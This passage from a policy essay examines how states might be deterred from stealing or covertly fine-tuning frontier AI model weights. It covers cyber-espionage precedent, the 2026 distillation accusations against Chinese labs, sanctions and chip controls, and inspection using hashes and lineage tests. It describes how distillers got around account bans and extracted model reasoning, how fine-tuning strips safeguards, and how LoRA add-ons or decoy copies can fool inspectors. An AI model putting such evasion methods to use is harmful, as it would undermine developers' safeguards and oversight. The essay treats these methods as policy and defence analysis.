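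Charges also come slowly. Hackers stole the records of nearly 80 million customers from the health insurer Anthem in late 2014, and the Justice Department announced charges in May 2019. A stolen model is most valuable for about six months, so officials deciding whether to steal one would have little reason to fear a charge that might come four and a half years later against a junior colleague.

### Status, thrills and money

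Nguyen's dissertation offers the most developed argument that criminal charges can deter even when no arrest is likely. She calls them "bare" indictments, because the accused live in countries that won't hand them over. Her theory is that public charges mark the accused, and through them their government, as criminals. Whether this matters depends on what they wanted:

- Status seekers lose the prestige they were hoping to gain.
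- Thrill seekers may decide that the shame and worry outweigh the excitement.
- Profit seekers still have the money.

She puts China in the first group because its leaders see scientific and commercial success as a source of national prestige and don't want the world to think China stole it.

North Korea is her main example of a profit seeker. In February 2021 the United States published charges against three members of the Lazarus Group, a team of state hackers. By her count, they had stolen at least $872.5 million in less than five years, about 3% of North Korea's economic output in 2020. The charges didn't deter the group, which investigators blamed for another theft, of more than $600 million, in March 2022.

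Her examples of thrill seekers are two Iranians whom the United States charged in November 2018 over SamSam, a program that locked victims' files until they paid. It had hit more than 200 organisations, including hospitals and city governments, and no new SamSam attacks appear to have followed the charges. But the pair had collected over $6 million in ransom, so profit is at least as plausible a motive. If they had carried on, it would have been easy to classify them as profit seekers and keep the theory. They may also have switched to a different program, or stopped because the United States, alongside the charges, sanctioned two other Iranians and published the addresses of the digital wallets involved.

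The theory therefore needs a way to establish motives before the outcome is known, but it's still useful for thinking about stolen models. A government that presents a powerful model as proof of its country's technical talent has a lot of prestige to lose if a foreign laboratory shows that the model was derived from one developed in California. A lineage test would undermine that prestige more directly than charges against a few officers. But a hacking unit that uses a stolen model in secret gains no prestige from it, so exposure doesn't threaten the benefit it wanted. And if Nguyen is right about profit seekers, shame won't deter a state that wants to make money by selling access to a stolen model, and deterring it would require a loss of customers or a penalty.

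### Shaping espionage instead of deterring it

Some intelligence analysts think deterrence is the wrong goal. States have always spied, and the secrets their agencies need are now mostly on computers, so an agency that gave up hacking would fail at its job. These analysts think the victim should try to *shape* espionage by making it harder, slower and less rewarding, and by steering it away from the targets where it would do the most damage. They would save deterrence for the few acts that the victim can't tolerate.

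After Operation Aurora, American policy seems to have aimed more at shaping Chinese espionage than deterring it. The Obama administration let China know that spying on the U.S. government was unwelcome but expected, while stealing on behalf of companies would harm relations. This distinction was clear in 2015, after hackers took the personal records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which handles background checks on federal staff. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and that American spies would have done the same given the chance. The Justice Department has never filed charges specifically over that theft.

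On the most generous reading, this policy worked for about two years. The United States caused some of its later weakness by confusing the message. The charges against APT10 in 2018 covered a break-in to a US Navy personnel database as well as theft from companies. In 2020 the United States charged Chinese soldiers with stealing data on 145 million people from Equifax, a credit agency, although China may have wanted the data to identify American spies. In 2021 it imposed sanctions on Russia partly for a huge operation through the software company SolarWinds, which it had described as intelligence gathering. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans objected to all foreign spying, and that China would therefore gain nothing by holding back from one kind.

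Shaping rivals' behavior is also difficult because they can go right up to the limit if a government says exactly what it will punish, but don't know what to avoid if it stays vague.

A policy of shaping weight theft would accept that states will try to steal weights. It would aim to make attempts rare and expensive, and to limit what a thief can do with the model. Lineage tests fit that last aim quite well, but they could push a thief to use the model secretly for hacking or AI research, which could be more dangerous than selling subscriptions to it.

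### Where frontier weights fall under the norm

The 2015 agreement bans the theft of trade secrets only when it is done "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Under this rule, a government may steal a missile design for its army but not a turbine design for its national turbine maker. The G20 group of large economies endorsed the same principle later that year. International law adds little to this, since it does not generally forbid states to spy through computer networks.

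The principle depends on motive, which an investigator often can't determine. FireEye gives the example of navigation technology, which is useful to an air force, a coastguard and an electronics company. One Chinese group broke into an American software company in 2012 and came back in 2014 and 2016 to look at files on the same kind of project. Without knowing who received the files, FireEye couldn't be sure whether the intrusions were spying or commercial theft.

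Model weights are an even harder case. A turbine design mostly helps someone make turbines, but a stolen model could both sort intercepted messages for an intelligence agency and answer a company's paying customers. The agency could give a copy to a state-owned company years after the theft. Chinese leaders may also believe that helping a strategic industry serves the nation rather than individual companies, which would let them say they had kept the promise. That could explain why commercial theft continued under Made in China 2025, a national plan to catch up in areas such as computer chips and aircraft engines, which are no more strategic than AI.

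Network logs may show that a foreign service copied a file, but not what it did with the file afterwards. Lineage tests could help here, because a match between the stolen weights and a product on sale is good evidence of commercial use. Governments that would have tolerated the theft as spying could then treat it as a breach of the norm. The accused state might reply that it took the weights for security reasons and a company misused them, or that the company stole them itself, but it would at least have to explain why it allowed the sale.

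A match between stolen weights and a model that a spy agency uses for its own work would suggest that the theft was traditional espionage, of a kind the victim's own intelligence services might also carry out. Some of the most harmful uses of stolen weights are therefore among those that states condemn least under the existing norm.

Governments could instead adopt a norm against stealing frontier weights for any purpose. That norm would be easier to check and would cover secret use. But the United States would have to accept the same limit on its own agencies, and China might doubt that it would do so. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* argues, using data on official accusations from 2000 to 2023, that repeated accusations can help build a shared sense of what states should not do. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights, so this process hasn't started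 for weights.

### How much of the record applies to weights

The known cases of state cyber espionage are a badly biased sample. They leave out the break-ins that officials called off for fear of exposure and the ones that nobody noticed, so they could make deterrence look weaker or stronger than it is.

Governments also choose which intrusions to make public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* warns that repeatedly accusing the same few states gives the public a distorted picture of cyber conflict. *Strategic Publicity?*, a thesis on US public attributions from 2010 to 2020, finds that they came through four channels and that relations with the accused state had no systematic effect on their timing. China was responding to a mixture of signals from different offices, so the record is a poor test of what a consistent policy could achieve.

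Some lessons from cyber espionage still apply to model weights. Lack of proof does not seem to have been the main obstacle to deterrence. Mandiant identified the unit and some of its officers in 2013, and nothing changed for over a year. The measures that may have made a difference, such as charges, an arrest and the prospect of sanctions, all threatened consequences. A better lineage test is therefore unlikely to deter much by itself.

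The value of fewer attempts depends on which ones a state gives up. A state that made 20 attempts to steal a model, each with a 10% chance of success, would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the attempts by 90%, as in FireEye's figures, would leave two and lower that chance to 19%. But FireEye described the hacking that remained in 2016 as more focused and calculated. If the state dropped its careless attempts and put its best people on the last two, with a 50% chance each, it would still have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Less theft nearly always means less harm when the targets are ordinary trade secrets, but one successful theft may be enough to give a state a model's weights.

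The record may understate what lineage tests could do, because a customer can ask for a test of an AI model. The secrets stolen in these cases were mostly used inside factories and offices, and a customer who bought a steel pipe or a solar panel usually could not tell whether the maker had used stolen documents. Exposure therefore embarrassed the hackers but rarely affected sales. The history of attribution offers little evidence of how a state-owned company would behave if it expected its buyers to check. The dispute that began in September 2026, when American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, may provide some, although those companies are accused of copying answers and not weights.

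## Whether a proven finding leads to punishment

In January 1961, while governments were arguing over a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?". Most of the debate was about how to catch a country that cheated. Iklé argued that catching it wasn't enough, because a government tempted to cheat also thinks about what will happen if it gets caught. Even if the inspectors are excellent, it will go ahead if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", as Roberts (2001) quotes him in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

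In a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé sorted the possible reactions to a violation into four kinds: world opinion, the injured country's political response, military steps to restore the earlier balance, and steps that go further. He expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". Sanctions might restrain a cautious government more than a reckless one, but the injured country would find them hard to keep up if they interfered with its other plans.

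Restoring the balance has a flaw that Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheater gains if nobody notices the violation, and is only back where it started if the other side notices and catches up. Getting caught has to leave the cheater worse off than complying would have. Iklé thought this would take a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which would have to spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous arms race.

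Many of the obvious responses to weight theft end the thief's advantage sooner but don't punish the thief. The developer can tighten its security and release a better model, and software companies can repair the flaws that the thief was using the stolen model to find.

### Why caught states often get away with it

Roberts, writing forty years after Iklé, found that doubts about evidence had become a bigger obstacle than Iklé expected. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, the "Yellow Rain" affair. The administration failed to convince many friendly governments, which concluded that they couldn't trust the United States to get its evidence right. The Clinton administration later failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical factory it had bombed in Sudan was involved in weapons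 work. Roberts adds that some allies probably found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. A better lineage test could help with sincere doubts, but not with doubts raised to avoid acting.

Other governments may also accept the evidence but not care much. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian countries took little in Iraq's. A government with no AI industry of its own loses almost nothing when someone steals an American company's weights, and it might welcome the cheap model that results.

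The injured country may hold back from punishment because it fears retaliation or depends on the goods it would have to ban. In 2012 a congressional committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American phone networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it, according to a joint report on Chinese AI models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China.

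Strong evidence doesn't remove these obstacles. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, an American study, examines four historical violations, including the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, in a place where a missile defence treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. Despite six years of good evidence, it admitted the violation only in 1989, when the United States had made removing the radar a condition of a new nuclear weapons treaty and the Soviet Union wanted that treaty enough to stop ignoring the evidence.

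Responses sometimes work faster. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, thought sanctions had helped push its leaders towards a nuclear agreement. But North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Roberts found few cases of a violator returning to compliance without a change of regime.

### What the distillation accusations rested on

In AI, the closest test of Iklé's question is the series of 2026 accusations that Chinese companies distilled American models. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

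Anthropic's evidence came from its own access records, in which it compared internet addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and the servers the accounts used. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others led to individual DeepSeek researchers. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic did not cite any lineage test of the Chinese models.

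In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to produce Kimi K3, Moonshot's new flagship (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers soon complained that nobody had shown any evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). China insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

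Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, gave a more specific reply, mocking the idea that Moonshot could have distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. This is a good argument that Moonshot didn't build K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It doesn't rule out that Moonshot added some of them late in training, or that it used answers from older Claude models. It also assumes that Moonshot had no access to Fable before 1 July.

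On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies repeated the claim that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. They listed which American models each company had copied from, roughly when, and which abilities it was after, but that account does not explain how they know. At least one date is also wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until late September 2025. The mistake doesn't make the main accusation false, but an accused company can use it to cast doubt on the rest.

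The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, added that the advisory offered no evidence.

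Anthropic published much more detail on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and now accused seven Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's campaign had peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic again drew its evidence from accounts and traffic.

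Access records are good evidence that a company collected Claude's answers. They are weaker evidence that the answers improved its models, the point the researchers in Shen's article disputed. A lineage test that worked on distilled models could help settle this, but current tests are weakest on such models.

Anthropic also found that Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A lineage test run through Kimi's public service might therefore have tested Claude itself and reported a match even if Kimi did not derive from Claude. When a company has published its model's weights, examiners can avoid this problem by testing a copy on their own computers.

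Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has long supported the export controls that restrict their chip supply, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. But its accusation is detailed enough that the basic claim of large-scale copying is hard to dismiss, and Beijing replied partly by saying that distillation is acceptable.

### What the accused companies did next

Moonshot did not stop after the February accusation. Anthropic's September figures for both Moonshot and DeepSeek are higher than its February ones.

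| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists MiniMax among the seven. The real growth could be smaller than it looks, because the two sets of figures cover different lengths of time and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic. Still, there is no sign that being named made any of the three stop.

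It is less certain that Moonshot took data from Fable 5 in particular. Anthropic mentions one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos class of models, but reports that the requests Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line. The public case for Fable's role in K3 therefore depends mostly on the US government's word.

Moonshot and DeepSeek did suffer one harm that no government imposed. They had exposed their customers' secrets to an American company by forwarding requests to Claude. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to China's army, had uploaded surveillance footage of a person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded working passwords for a Russian government database. Such exposure gives customers a reason to leave even if they don't care about American intellectual property, though nobody has yet reported that any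 did.

### What the United States did next

The US government's response to the accusations was cautious. Its main tool for punishing a foreign technology company is the Entity List, which names organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. By June 2026 the government had come close to adding DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services. The White House held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). Iklé had warned in 1961 that an injured country might not want to answer a violation if doing so would endanger policies that seemed "more promising and important".

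The September advisory did not announce any penalty either. The three immediate steps it recommended were all for American AI companies: watching for suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers they gave to suspected distillers, and sharing information. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a response of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American open models. Legal action has played little visible part. A developer could sue for breach of its terms of service, but the accounts were in false names, and many of the accused have little property that an American court could seize.

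Listing might not have achieved much anyway. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, but in September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, called Zhipu's model the most capable open model for hacking so far.

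Two other measures seem to have done more. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation and separated its models from each other more strictly. Distillers had used such edits to extract Claude's reasoning. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in foreign data centres. The rule closed off a way of using Nvidia's chips without importing them.

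The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because defences against distillation had improved. The chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing. These claims come from unnamed people, some of whom may want to exaggerate the damage. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes similar trouble across the industry.

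In Snyder's terms, both measures look more like denial than punishment. They make it harder to copy Claude or train a rival to it, and they would have the same effect on a company never accused of anything. A Chinese laboratory that expects to lose its foreign chips whatever it does has no reason to stop distilling and, if anything, has more reason to continue, because distillation saves computing power.

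### The customers who stayed

Supporters of tracing expect customers to punish a thief even if governments don't. The House committees' investigation from April to November 2026 found American companies still adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

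Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take six months. The figures come from IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

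Some of this information may date from before September, when the accusations against Alibaba became detailed, so it doesn't prove that the companies considered the accusations and decided to stay. But the committees found no general retreat, and developers elsewhere showed no sign of one either. Chen and Li report that Chinese models were used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row up to early September on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The most popular Chinese model came from Tencent, which the American agencies had not accused.

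Airbnb and DoorDash also told the committees that they had downloaded the models and had never paid a Chinese developer. If they stopped using the models, Alibaba would lose some influence and perhaps some future business, but no current income from either company. Publishing a model for free therefore protects its maker from much of the loss a customer boycott would cause.

The committees also describe how quickly such models become hard to trace. A company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. If a government banned a stolen model and everything derived from it, lineage tests could help officials recognise the derivatives, since most of the companies selling them would have no reason to disguise them as carefully as a spy agency would.

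### From copied answers to stolen weights

Stealing weights differs from distillation in ways that could make the response either stronger or weaker.

Stealing weights is more clearly wrong than distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. Distillation breaks a developer's terms of service, and some of the accounts used for it involved crimes such as using false identities and stolen credit cards, but the practice itself is common and its legal status is disputed. Breaking into a company's network and copying a secret file is a crime almost everywhere. Beijing could not defend that as normal industry practice and would have to deny it. The theft would also be a much greater loss to the developer, so American officials would probably feel more pressure to act.

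But the culprit here would be a government, whereas the companies accused of distillation sell products, need chips and want foreign users. The agencies claimed only that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. Officials may be willing to restrict Moonshot but reluctant to confront the Ministry of State Security, which can retaliate. They might also hesitate because their own agencies steal secrets, and the norm that Obama and Xi agreed to in 2015 covers only theft for commercial gain.

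Evidence would also be harder to get if the weights were stolen. Distillers had to keep sending requests to Anthropic's servers, which let Anthropic count, trace and eventually block them. A thief with the weights never needs to contact the developer again. Lineage tests would therefore matter more after a theft than they did in the distillation dispute, if there were a public model to test.

In the worked example, the thief's best choice depends on how likely a government is to respond to a proven theft. The example assumed a 50% chance, but below about 44%, the thief does better by using the model openly than by hiding it. At 10%, open use would yield 5.87 and secret use 3.94, so a state could gain substantially by selling a recognisable copy of a stolen model.

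The record on distillation suggests that a 50% chance of punishment may be too high an estimate for a commercial copy that rivals could tolerate. For stolen frontier weights it is probably about right, because the case would be clearer and the loss greater. But a state can't estimate the chance from precedent, since no government has yet had to respond to a confirmed theft of such weights. The United States hasn't declared what it would do, and Gekker and colleagues want a national strategy that says so.

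### What would hurt a state that hides the model

Even a severe response may not affect a state that uses the model only inside its own agencies. The table gives rough judgements of the main options.

| Response | Harm if the state sells or publishes the model | Harm if it uses the model only internally | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market bans | High if large markets join | Almost none | Customers want cheap models |
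| Chip controls | High | Moderate for research, low for hacking | Already in force against China |
| Sanctions on officials and companies | Moderate | Low | Spies rarely need foreign banks |
| Broad trade sanctions | High | High | Costly for both sides |
| Counter-operations | Low | Moderate | Someone has to find the model |
| Sabotage of AI projects | High | High | Risk of escalation |

Market bans are the response that lineage tests support best, but a secretive state has less reason to fear them than any other response because it has no product on the market to ban.

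Chip controls reach further, because even a hidden model needs hardware. An intelligence service would be foolish to run stolen weights in a rented data centre in Malaysia, so the November rule would hardly affect it directly. The rule could still affect it indirectly if Chinese companies that lose their foreign computing compete for chips at home. That would hurt a state trying to speed up its AI research much more than one trying to break into foreign networks, which takes few chips.

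A government can also use up this threat. China already faces heavy chip controls, so the United States can threaten it only with whatever tightening remains. It might get more by offering to relax some controls in return for good behaviour. The National Institute for Public Policy asks whether, in each historical violation, combining inducements with penalties worked better than using either alone, and the Krasnoyarsk case suggests that the combination can work better. Relaxing chip controls would be politically difficult, though, because many in Washington want to keep them whatever China does about theft.

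Sanctions on named officers or contractors have the same weakness as the indictments of Chinese hackers: they fall on people who had little say in the decision. Broad trade sanctions would hurt the whole state regardless of how it used the model. They would also hurt the country that imposed them, much as Iklé's double sacrifice implies, and Beijing has already promised countermeasures over distillation, a more modest matter.

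Counter-operations target the stolen model itself. American agencies already seize hackers' domains and delete their software from victims' computers. They could also try to break into the data centre that holds a stolen model and delete or corrupt it. The thief could recover from one offline backup, though it might no longer trust its own systems. A safer option is to use the developer's original copy, which presumably has the same capabilities as the stolen one, to find the software flaws that the thief is likely to find and get them repaired. That could make a model stolen for hacking much less valuable. It requires no retaliation or public accusation, but it is restoration in Iklé's sense, so a thief that expects it still risks little by trying.

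The most severe option is the sabotage described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which could go as far as open attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call a standoff based on such threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A secret project is as vulnerable to sabotage as a commercial one, if the attacker can find it.

Such threats are believable only if a great deal is at stake. A government might well attack a rival's data centres if it thought the rival was months away from an overwhelming military advantage. It is very unlikely to attack over the theft of a model that will be ordinary within a year, and the spy agency that copied the model knows that. American data centres would also be easy targets for retaliation. The threat would be more credible if the stolen weights were helping the rival build something far more dangerous, but the rival would then also be keenest to keep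 them.

The responses that could hurt a state using a model in secret, for its own purposes, depend mainly on intelligence about where the model is and how it is being used. A government can break into a data centre or privately warn a rival without public proof. Market bans and joint sanctions do require public proof, which a lineage test can provide. The test is therefore most useful for supporting the penalties that such a state can best withstand.

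A private warning could still have some effect if the rival wanted something from the United States, such as a trade agreement or access to chips. The Soviet Union gave up its radar when it wanted a treaty. But a pending agreement gives the injured country a reason to keep quiet, as the White House did over DeepSeek in the weeks before Trump met Xi.

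## Covert fine-tuning of weights a state already holds

A state that already holds a model's weights doesn't need to break into the developer's network. It may have downloaded an open model, licensed one for its own data centres, bought one under an export permit or received one from an ally under an agreement. Better security at the developer can't stop such a state from breaking the terms, because it would do so by fine-tuning its own copy.

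Open release gives the developer the least control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers can't see what people do with published weights. Z.AI, which publishes some of the most capable open models, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, so this is partly a developer's account of its own limits. A licence or agreement at least names the holder and can give the developer or another government a right to inspect.

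### What a state would want to change

Removing safeguards is the easiest change, and a state may not have to make it itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of the open text models in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

Adding military skills to a model takes suitable data and some engineering. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes several Chinese attempts. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose the overall settings for jamming an enemy's radar and a separate learning program to make quick adjustments during a simulated air battle. The jamming strategy's score rose by about 25–31%. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to direct the computer-controlled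 forces in training simulations.

Surveillance requires less specialised skills. Cheung cites research on police work in the Chinese city of Yueqing, where a model based on Llama could summarise incidents and sort reports. Such a model could also search social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records.

Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own projects. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence by the American security company Recorded Future, warns that those who build or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work. A better score in a simulation also doesn't mean that anyone has built a working jammer.

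There is even less public evidence about how much fine-tuning could improve a model's hacking. A developer can measure this before release by fine-tuning the model for misuse and testing the result. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and found such tests for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. A government negotiating terms for any of the other nine would probably have to run its own tests.

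### Was the copy altered, how, and by whom?

The holder of a licensed model usually admits where it came from, so an inspector needs to know how someone has modified the model since its release. Casper and colleagues treat this as separate from the question of origin.

The simplest way to detect a change to the weights is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from the whole file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so a file whose hash matches the developer's is the original. A good lineage test gives the same result after most changes, so it can identify a stolen model that has been modified but can't show whether anyone has fine-tuned it.

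| What the holder did | Exact file comparison | Lineage test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | Related |
| Changed one weight | Different | Related |
| Fine-tuned the model on military data | Different | Usually related |
| Stored the weights less precisely | Different | Usually related |
| Put the fine-tuning in a separate add-on file | Same for the main file | Related |
| Replaced the model with an unrelated one | Different | Usually unrelated |

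A different hash doesn't prove a breach, because the holder may only have compressed the model to run on cheaper chips. A matching hash doesn't prove compliance either, since the holder could have used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Cheung describes LoRA as crucial to Chinese work on Llama. An inspector therefore has to check everything the computer loads. The holder could also show the inspector a clean copy and run an altered one in another building.

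Finding out how the model changed is harder. An inspector with both files can subtract one from the other to see which weights moved, but the differences don't readily show what the model learned. Testing the model's behaviour is more informative, for example by checking whether it refuses fewer requests or hacks better than the original. Even then, the cause may be innocent, as Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident. An agreement that bans every undeclared change would therefore be easier to check than one that bans only harmful changes.

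In principle, a holder could prove cryptographically that it trained the model only in a permitted way. Casper and colleagues judge that such proofs currently require far too much computation for models with billions of weights. A proof about one copy also wouldn't show what the holder had done with another.

Lineage tests can help identify who made the change. A government caught with an uncensored model might say it had downloaded a hobbyist's version. If its copy is closer to a published uncensored version than to the original, that explanation becomes more plausible. If the copy resembles no published uncensored version, the government or one of its contractors probably made the change.

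### What inspections could change

A state that already holds the weights always succeeds, so *q* rises from 0.5 in the worked example to 1. Fine-tuning is cheap, so *C* drops to a level that can be treated as 0. The payoff from a secret breach is then V − s·d·a·r·L. *V* is now only the value of the forbidden change, since the state can already use the model for everything the terms allow. The chance that an examiner recognises the change as a breach is now *d*.

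Suppose V is 1 and d·a·r·L is still 6.3. If the breach has a one in ten chance of surfacing, the state gains 0.37. If the chance is two in ten, the state loses 0.26, so it does better by keeping to the terms. The break-even chance is about 0.16.

Inspections wouldn't have to be very thorough to make that difference. If they uncovered one in nine of the breaches that would otherwise stay hidden, the chance of a breach coming to light would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. The same increase would hardly matter for secret theft in the original example, where it lowers the payoff only from 3.69 to 3.37. Deterrence by detection is more promising for covert fine-tuning because the state has less to gain and an agreement can specify where inspectors should look.

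This result depends on the breach being worth little. If it were worth 3, the chance of surfacing would have to exceed about 0.48, and if it were worth 7, even certain exposure wouldn't deter it. The break-even chance also depends on the examiners' skill. If they recognised only half of all forbidden changes, it would rise to about 0.29 for a breach worth 1, so inspections that achieved a 0.2 chance would fail to deter it.

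Deterrence also depends on the chance that anyone responds to a breach. If that chance were 5% instead of 50%, d·a·r·L would fall to 0.63. A state could then expect to gain from a breach worth 1 even if it announced the breach itself, which is roughly what happened with ChatBIT.

### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is a version of Llama that Chinese researchers fine-tuned for military intelligence. They worked at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, and at two civilian universities. They described the model in an academic paper in June 2024, and Reuters reported on it on 1 November in an article that Dawn published as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The paper named Llama as the starting point, so nobody needed a lineage test to identify it.

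The researchers trained the model on about 100,000 military dialogues. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and answer questions, and later perhaps to help with strategic planning and command decisions. In one of their examples, ChatBIT correctly described a US Army research laboratory, while Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, got it wrong. Reuters couldn't confirm ChatBIT's abilities, and the researchers didn't say whether anyone had put it into service.

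Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. The small dataset is a fair reason to doubt that ChatBIT gained many new abilities, but fine-tuning normally needs far less data than the original training. Meta also had an interest in playing the episode down.

Meta's terms prohibited using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". Meta told Reuters that any use by China's army was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the terms on a model that anyone could download.

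It isn't entirely clear which terms the researchers broke. Reuters identified the model as Llama 2. Cheung also links it to Llama 2, but describes a model that Meta introduced in early 2023 and trained on a trillion tokens. That description fits the first Llama, which Meta released for research and non-commercial use. A lineage test could probably tell the two apart, and this is one of the few questions about ChatBIT it could help answer. An examiner would need ChatBIT's weights or enough of its output.

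The Reuters report had few consequences that would deter other researchers from doing the same. On 4 November, three days after it appeared, Meta allowed more than a dozen US agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, to use Llama for defence work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). Fortune (2024) noted that this was much the same kind of use as ChatBIT, except that the Chinese researchers didn't have permission. Meta was entitled to make this exception, but it made the ban harder to present as a general principle against military AI.

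Governments also did little. The United States expressed concern. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, a July 2025 commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), observed that worries among Asian security analysts had not yet led to any significant policy response.

The RSIS commentary also cites the restrictive licence on BigScience's BLOOM as an example of how open developers can build guardrails. Yet Recorded Future judges it very likely that China's army and defence industry have built intelligence tools on models from BigScience, Meta and OpenAI. BLOOM's licence may have discouraged law-abiding users, but there is no sign that it discouraged the Chinese army or defence industry.

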